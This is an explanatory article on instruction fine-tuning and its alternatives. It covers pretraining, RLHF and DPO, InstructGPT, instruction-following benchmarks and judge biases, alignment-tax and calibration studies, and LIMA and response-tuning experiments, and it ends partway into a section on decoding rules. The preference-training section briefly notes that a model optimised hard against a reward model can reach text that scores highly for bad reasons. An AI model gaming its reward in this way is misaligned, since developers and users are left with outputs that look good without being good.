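# Alternatives to fine-tuning for making language models follow instructions

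## How language models are trained to follow instructions

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Before release, developers usually train the base model further, on example answers and on people's judgements of its answers, until it responds to requests as an assistant would. This stage is called post-training. Its simplest part is instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses.

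Some researchers think fine-tuning weakens the model's other abilities. Others think it is largely unnecessary, because a good prompt, a change made while the model runs, or different pretraining data could also make the model follow instructions.

A base model given the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may respond with "Give me a recipe for cake" and go on listing requests, because a line like that is one item in a list on many web pages. A fine-tuned model responds with the recipe. The example comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024). A base model can also respond to a question with more questions. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, a base model responds to "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

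Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asks GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The fine-tuned version's answer began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

### Next-token prediction

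A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the model adds one token, then uses the extended text to predict the next (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026).

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Pretraining treats questions and answers the same way, because both are text to predict.

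A base model can still perform many tasks if the prompt contains worked examples. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed this with GPT-3, typically using 10 to 100 examples. But the user has to write the prompt so that the answer they want is also the likely continuation of the text.

### Instruction fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps the same kind of loss. What changes is the data. Given k pairs of instructions and responses, training looks for weights that minimise

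loss = (1/k) × the sum over all pairs of −log p(response | instruction)

where p(response | instruction) is the probability the model gives to the whole response once it has read the instruction. That probability is a product over the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the model receives a correction at every token of the answer. It receives none for the tokens of the instruction. Developers usually mask those out, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users will ask.

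The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is also usually 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, according to The RLHF Book.

A chat template is a short piece of code that marks where the request ends and the model's answer begins. It wraps each message in special tokens and labels it with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's. The wrapped text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then writes until it generates an end-of-answer token. Every training response ends with that token, so fine-tuning teaches the model to stop as well as to answer. A base model that happens to start giving a tiramisu recipe may continue with whatever text tends to follow recipes on the web.

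The change appears quickly. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, the reader fine-tunes a base model of about one billion parameters (weights) and prints its answers every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and then stops.

### Preference training

An example answer shows the model one good response, but not which of two passable responses people prefer. Preference training adds this information, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

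People first compare several responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score. For a preferred response and a rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that a person would pick the preferred response. A lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction people chose. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero.

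In the next step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that optimises hard against it can reach text that scores highly for bad reasons. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

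reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If training has made a response a hundred times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the penalty subtracts 4.6β from the reward. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model, which has normally already been through instruction fine-tuning. The penalty therefore does not hold the model to the behaviour of the original base model.

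Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Both methods limit how far the trained model moves from a fixed reference model.

### Where midtraining sits

Many developers now add a stage called "midtraining" between pretraining and post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and define it as a phase of training on more specialised data, often code, mathematics and text in instruction format, mixed with ordinary pretraining data. Midtraining is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, and the model still learns by predicting the next token.

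*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on another 100 billion. The midtraining mixture included instruction data to prepare the models for later training.

"Base model" usually means a model after pretraining and any midtraining, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, but such a model may already have been trained on many instructions with their answers. If a base model follows instructions in an experiment, the midtraining data may be the reason. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tested two models. They used Llama-2-7B, whose developers did not fully disclose its training data, and an early OLMo model, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data.

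### InstructGPT

The procedure that combined these steps dates from early 2022. Researchers had first developed learning from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to narrower language tasks such as summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions of almost any kind.

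They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

- The contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from users of OpenAI's service.
- The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
- The team trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model, with the drift penalty, on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

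The resulting models, called InstructGPT, came in three sizes. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, with 175 billion parameters each, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time.

The most important comparison for alternatives to fine-tuning is between InstructGPT and GPT-3 given a prompt with examples to make it follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the best one. The prompt helped GPT-3 a good deal, but raters still preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time. Such a short search is a weak test of what prompting can do, but later work on prompting has had to improve on that result.

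The figures should be discounted somewhat, partly because most of the test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, the results did not change significantly when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that users had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The preferences still came from a small and mostly English-speaking group.

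The type of instruction data also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language-processing tasks as instructions. InstructGPT beat both resulting models in nearly four out of five comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the fact that such collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

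### How instruction following is measured

Training a model to follow instructions barely changes its scores on ordinary tests of knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, which they had made from it by fine-tuning on conversations. Fine-tuning raised the score from 47.0 to 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 2.61 to 6.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench, their own test.

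MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model being tested has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong language model, originally GPT-4, marks each answer out of 10, and the final score is the average over all 160 answers.

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a fixed opponent both respond to 805 instructions, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity, and interpreting a win rate requires knowing which model was the opponent. Hewitt and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of the same model as the opponent, which suits the question here better than a stronger model would. Against their fine-tuned copies, the unmodified Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 2.4% and the early OLMo model had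 one of 4.7%.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that needs no judge because a short program can check whether each instruction was followed. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The strict score is based on the response as written, while the loose score disregards stray formatting and an opening line like "Sure, here it is". Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 84% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 77% of prompts.

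This objectivity limits what the test can measure. A program cannot tell whether a text has a funny tone, and it will pass a worthless essay of the right length. Models may also learn the test's particular constraints. IFBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes as newer and more challenging, has 58 types of constraint. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench.

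### What a judge model can get wrong

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are only as good as their judges. Zheng and colleagues documented several faults in the models of 2023:

- Order. When they swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept to its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%.
- Length. They padded answers by restating a list without adding anything. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for it in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
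- Mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. With a reference solution in front of it the failures dropped to 3.

Length has caused the most trouble in practice. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only how wordy they asked one GPT-4 model to be, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. They correct for this with a statistical model that splits each verdict into parts due to the language model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length part to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and AlpacaEval's rankings moved closer to those from human votes. The correction is incomplete, however, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024)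 reports that length instructions alone could still move a model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

Newer judges still have this problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found biases that can distort model rankings and a preference for long answers that varies by model family, so a correction developed for one judge may not work for another.

GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts was close to 100% when one model was far better, but about 70% when the two models were close. A judge like GPT-4 can therefore be trusted to tell a base model from a fine-tuned one. It is much less dependable when a clever prompt comes within a few points of fine-tuning, and many of the disputed comparisons are that close.

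### Two separate claims

Criticism of fine-tuning tends to run together two claims that need different evidence.

The "sacrifice" claim is that fine-tuning weakens the model's other abilities. Researchers can test this by measuring the same model, before and after fine-tuning, on tasks that the fine-tuning did not target. The "patch" claim is that fine-tuning adds late in training what the base model already has or could have learned earlier. Researchers can test this by leaving the weights unchanged and seeing how well other methods make the model follow instructions, or by moving the fine-tuning data into pretraining and measuring what later fine-tuning still adds.

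Whether a model loses anything in fine-tuning is a separate question from whether it needs fine-tuning to become an assistant. It might lose nothing and still not have needed it, or lose a good deal and have had no other way of becoming an assistant.

Both ideas are as old as InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the model, suggested that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. The same announcement warned of an "alignment tax", a drop on some academic tasks, along with a way to reduce it. OpenAI did not regard either point as a reason to stop fine-tuning. Others have drawn stronger conclusions, and the main positions are these:

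- Fine-tuning trades away other abilities, among them calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right.
- Knowledge and skill come from pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering (the superficial alignment hypothesis), so a prompt alone can make a base model act as an assistant.
- Developers can leave the base model's weights as they are and steer it while it runs, through a smaller fine-tuned model or by altering its internal state.
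- Instructions and responses belong in the pretraining data from the start.
- Human preferences and values belong there too, so that the model does not first learn behaviour that someone must later train out.
- Post-training should stay, because its losses are mostly avoidable and nothing else yet gives developers as much control for the money.

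## The case that fine-tuning trades away other abilities

A base model learns to imitate many kinds of text, and it spreads its predictions over many plausible continuations. Fine-tuning concentrates those predictions on the answer an assistant should give. Critics argue that the model loses abilities that depend on the wider spread, such as writing varied text or assigning low probability to doubtful answers. Most benchmarks have one correct answer per question, so they can miss this loss or even score it as an improvement.

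### Measuring the alignment tax

The usual measure of loss is the alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as

alignment tax = benchmark score before training − benchmark score after training

A positive number means the model got worse. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference but first averages the scores over many benchmarks.

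Fine-tuning can harm some abilities much more than others, and an average score can hide this. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training with DPO lowered a model's score by 0.55 points on extracting information and by 3.52 on writing JSON, a structured data format. On a routing task, where the model has to respond with one short label from a fixed list, the score fell by 30.16 points. The average loss, 11.4 points, isn't close to the loss on any of these tasks. The preferred answers in the training data were mostly wordy, which probably explains why the task with the shortest answers lost the most points.

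Even on a single benchmark, a model can lose abilities without its score falling. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training has a tax of zero, but it may now miss ten questions it used to get right and answer ten it used to miss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately. By this count, post-training a base model caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

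### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues worried that an alignment tax would give people a reason to keep using models without alignment training. To reduce the losses, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, and the resulting model is the one they called InstructGPT. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

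| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that require counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

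InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With one standard prompt, 69% of InstructGPT's answers were truthful and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's.

Some of the losses may reflect the form of the answer more than the model's ability to find it. DROP measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so answering in a full sentence lowers the score. GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' example answers scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9, slightly above the 35.3 of GPT-3 without fine-tuning. The model trained by reinforcement learning without pretraining text reached only 27.8 with four examples, so the examples did not remove its whole loss.

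### False facts from instruction data

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and other base models on public instruction datasets, using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

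Models fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and more useful answers than the same models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. The researchers traced many of the errors to the instruction data. Human experts marked the false or useless phrases in the answers, and about 72% of these phrases also appeared in that data. When asked for the longest word in English, one fully fine-tuned model answered "Hooptown U.S. A.". A training answer about Spokane, Washington, mentioned the city's nickname, "Hooptown USA". A model fine-tuned with LoRA gave the correct word, a 45-letter name for a lung disease.

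The length of the training answers also affected how often models made up facts. A model fine-tuned on long, expert forum answers tended to start correctly and then invent details to fill out the response. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and fine-tuned a second model on the shortened versions. In about half of the comparisons, only the model trained on long answers made up facts.

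These results count against full fine-tuning on the datasets of the time and less against fine-tuning in general, since LoRA is also fine-tuning. Meta's chat version of Llama-2 7B did better than every model Ghosh and colleagues trained, which they attribute to reinforcement learning from human feedback or to more or better data.

### Random numbers, games and poems

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning sacrifices other abilities comes from tasks with no single right answer. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four fine-tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Tulu-SFT had only instruction fine-tuning, Tulu-DPO added preference training, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning. The fourth, Llama-Instruct, was Meta's own assistant.

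In the first test, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model gave 7 somewhat too often, while the fine-tuned models strongly favoured it and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a chi-squared measure, which compares the observed frequencies with equal ones, the fine-tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, did not fix this in the 8B models. Much of the probability went to invalid outputs instead of the numbers they rarely gave.

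When the models had to write ten random numbers in a row, three of the four fine-tuned 70B models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as the base model's did. The fine-tuned models' sequences most often contained none, which would happen by chance about once in 650 tries.

This weakness matters little in itself, because any programming language can supply random numbers, but in games an opponent can exploit a predictable player. West and Potts had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. If a model gives rock a probability of 50%, the program plays paper and wins half the time. A model breaks even only if it gives each move a probability of one third. In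 hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one.

The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
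| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, and Tulu-SFT usually came second. In rock-paper-scissors, the fine-tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The scores probably overstate the practical disadvantage, because an ordinary opponent cannot see a model's probabilities and would have to learn its patterns over many rounds.

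West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. A base-model poem was judged the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant, and was preferred overall on only one. Three of Llama-Instruct's five coffee poems opened with the line "Rich aroma fills the air", while the most original coffee poem, from the base model, began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine".

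Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on people's preferences may steer a model away from original writing. Four topics and five poems per model are too few to establish this. The typical base-model poem also ranked low for overall preference, about tenth of 15.

West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks, tended to do worse on the random-number and game tasks. This suggests a trade-off, but all ten models come from the Llama 3.1 family and eight of them are fine-tuned, so the correlation may reflect little more than the difference between base and fine-tuned models. West and Potts leave open whether the trade-off is unavoidable.

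### Confident errors

Researchers usually use expected calibration error to measure how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9, but it gets only 42 right, an accuracy of 0.7. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.5 and it gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

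Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted an error as confident if that mean was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the fine-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many. Calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and by similar or larger amounts in the other pairs. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes.

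A model that is more confident about everything will also give more confident correct answers, so the number of confident errors alone does not show that its confidence has become less informative. Huang and colleagues report both counts, from which the share of confident answers that were wrong follows:

| Model | Confident correct answers, base → fine-tuned | Confident errors, base → fine-tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
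|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,690 → 4,766 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,727 → 6,727 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

After fine-tuning, the number of confident correct answers roughly doubled or tripled, but the number of confident errors grew by a much larger factor. Someone who trusts every answer with a confidence above 0.95 would therefore be wrong much more often with a fine-tuned model.

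This still does not prove that the model has become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If fine-tuning raised the model's confidence in every answer but kept the answers in the same order, more doubtful answers would pass the 0.95 threshold and the share of errors above it would rise. A user could then correct for this by setting a stricter threshold.

Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and used the agreement among them to predict which were right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' token probabilities still carried some information. Among answers with a probability above 0.95, they separated right from wrong with scores of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for a Qwen model. The study gives no matching scores for the base models, so its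 results only partly distinguish greater confidence from worse judgement.

The size of the increase also depends on the prompt. In a second comparison, which gave the base models example questions and the fine-tuned models their usual chat template, confident errors in Qwen3-8B rose 10-fold rather than 35-fold. The effect on accuracy is also inconsistent. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% in the main comparison but rises on both question sets in the study's separate breakdown. Confident errors increase throughout, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

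The chat template accounts for more of the increase in confident errors than Huang and colleagues suggest. They attribute most of it to the changed weights, but in their own counts, fine-tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with the template and 864 without it, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B made 637 and 108. The base models had made 63 and 18, so the weights do matter, but removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase in LLaMA-3-8B.

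Other researchers have found the same loss of calibration with different methods. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models directly for their confidence, fine-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, whether or not a chat template was used. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident on the knowledge test MMLU after instruction fine-tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found overconfidence in every language tested, including those unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data.

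### Why fine-tuning might cause these losses

One proposed cause is that preference training rewards a single best answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where β sets the strength of the drift penalty, the best solution has a known form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose two poems start out equally likely, the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The favoured poem becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. A slight preference becomes near certainty, even if many readers would have liked the second poem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research that concludes more generally that the standard method can target only a distribution with one peak, so the loss of diversity is inherent in the method.

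Huang and colleagues make a related argument about DPO and facts. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, however large the gap already is. A model that lacks the relevant fact can therefore still reduce the loss by becoming more certain. When they trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes through the same data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, then fell to 2,137. With a cap on the gap, confident errors never exceeded 1,612. This supports the explanation, although ten passes were a deliberate stress test.

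Huang and colleagues found that confident errors increased at every stage of one Llama 3.1 model's post-training, not only during preference training. They counted 63 in the base model, 258 after instruction fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Confident correct answers also increased at every stage, from 6.5% of questions to 24.6%.

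Scoring rules may also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by these scores favour models that guess.

Narrow training data is another likely cause. Example answers cover fewer styles and ideas than the web, and a model that fits them closely becomes limited in the same way. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the models that fitted the fine-tuning data best wrote the least varied text, and that adding more examples reduced variety further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety through the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published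 the weights from each stage. The versions trained to write out their reasoning learned from a narrow set of another model's reasoning, and their larger drop came during instruction fine-tuning. In the ordinary assistants, DPO had a larger effect. The effect of a training method therefore depended on the data that came before it.

Forgetting could explain losses on tasks such as translation. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and if the new data contains no translation, nothing in the training corrects the damage. InstructGPT recovered some of its lost performance when its developers mixed pretraining text back in, which fits this explanation.

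### Model size

Larger models do not reliably lose less of their other abilities. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, SQuAD scores after reinforcement learning without pretraining text fell by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion, though the larger models started with higher scores. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that variety decreased with size among post-trained models but not among base models, perhaps because larger models can fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. However, all three Tulu models played hide-and-seek better at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the word choices of larger models less.

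Apart from GPT-3, the models in the experiments on facts, randomness and confident errors had at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the confident-error study had 14 billion. The leading commercial models are publicly available only in fine-tuned form, so outside researchers cannot compare them before and after fine-tuning.

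## The case that the ability is already there and a prompt can bring it out

Fine-tuning would be easier to replace if it taught the model very little. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated this hypothesis in *LIMA* and predicted from it that a small set of example answers would be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

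### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, took 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in one style. For instance, the team dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters.

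Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Against GPT-4, they judged it at least as good in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's answer in the rest. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

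Further experiments with a smaller model suggested that better answers and more varied prompts in the training data help, while more data of the same kind does little. Adding 30 written dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its multi-turn conversations.

This is weak evidence about knowledge and skill. The forum essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests, and that a crowd worker's preference reveals little about whether a model can solve equations. The LIMA team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and it acknowledges that the people who wrote those had contact with the people who wrote training prompts. Most of the test prompts the team examined were somewhat related in format to a training example. On 20 that were not, however, LIMA gave excellent answers 45% of the time and failed 20%, not far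 from its overall results of 50% and 12%.

### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the hypothesis token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time.

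The tokens that changed mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of an answer. The words that carried the facts were usually the ones the base model already ranked first.

These percentages overstate how close the two models are, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had begun. An answer is the likely continuation of an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", but a base model working alone may never write that opening. It may also be hard to identify which tokens need to change, even if they are few. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine might match a strong one on 95% of moves and still have no way of finding the other 5%.

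### Training on responses without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues then asked how little training would make a base model follow instructions. In their first experiment, which they call response tuning, they trained the model on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA dataset, with a blank where each instruction would be. The loss is −log p(response | blank). Training makes responses of this kind more likely, but it gives the model no information about which response belongs to which instruction.

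Llama-2-7B trained on responses alone had a win rate of 43.3% against a copy trained on the same responses with their instructions, compared with 2.4% for the base model. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The responses could have revealed the instructions by restating them, but fewer than 10% did, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% with the restatements removed.

If this training did not teach the model to match responses to instructions, the base model could presumably do so already. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions with their responses and checked how often

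p(the instruction's own response | instruction) > p(the other instruction's response | instruction)

The inequality held 80.4% of the time in the base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% of the time in the instruction-tuned copy, compared with 50% for guessing. In OLMo, it held 74.5% of the time before instruction tuning and 74.3% after, so instruction tuning did not improve the matching in either model.

A base model can pass this test and still not follow instructions. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe, and the model gives a log probability of −300 to the recipe, −420 to a letter of complaint and −15 to another recipe request. It ranks the recipe above the letter, but it writes another request. Response tuning raises the probability of both recipes and letters. Once both are more likely than another request, the recipe is the most likely of the three, because the model already ranked it above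 the letter.

The test is easy, though, because telling a recipe from a letter takes much less skill than telling a correct recipe from one with a wrong quantity. The test is also noisy, since a long correct response can get a lower probability than a short irrelevant one. The result is good evidence that base models connect a request with the right kind of response, but we can infer little from it about whether the response they would choose is accurate.

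### Poems, sums and chess

Response tuning still teaches the model what a good answer looks like. In their second experiment, Hewitt and colleagues removed most of that information too, by fine-tuning on a single narrow task with between 374 and 1,000 examples. These are the resulting win rates, in percent, against the model fine-tuned on LIMA with instructions:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo |
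|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Requests for Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems responded in ordinary prose. The model trained on mathematics did too, although it wrongly traced Kentucky's name to a "Col. James Kent". The mathematics model kept the style of its training data for requests that resembled mathematics problems. In most of its other responses, the only trace of that style was the four hash signs and a number that had ended the training answers.

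Chess was the exception, and the model trained on it responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games start with one of a few moves, making the opening extremely predictable.

A developer who fine-tunes a model for one task may therefore unintentionally get a general chatbot. The researchers recommend testing such a model as a chatbot.

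### Three rules in place of training

In the third experiment there was no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that give each token a score, and combined them with the base model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(sum of the scores)

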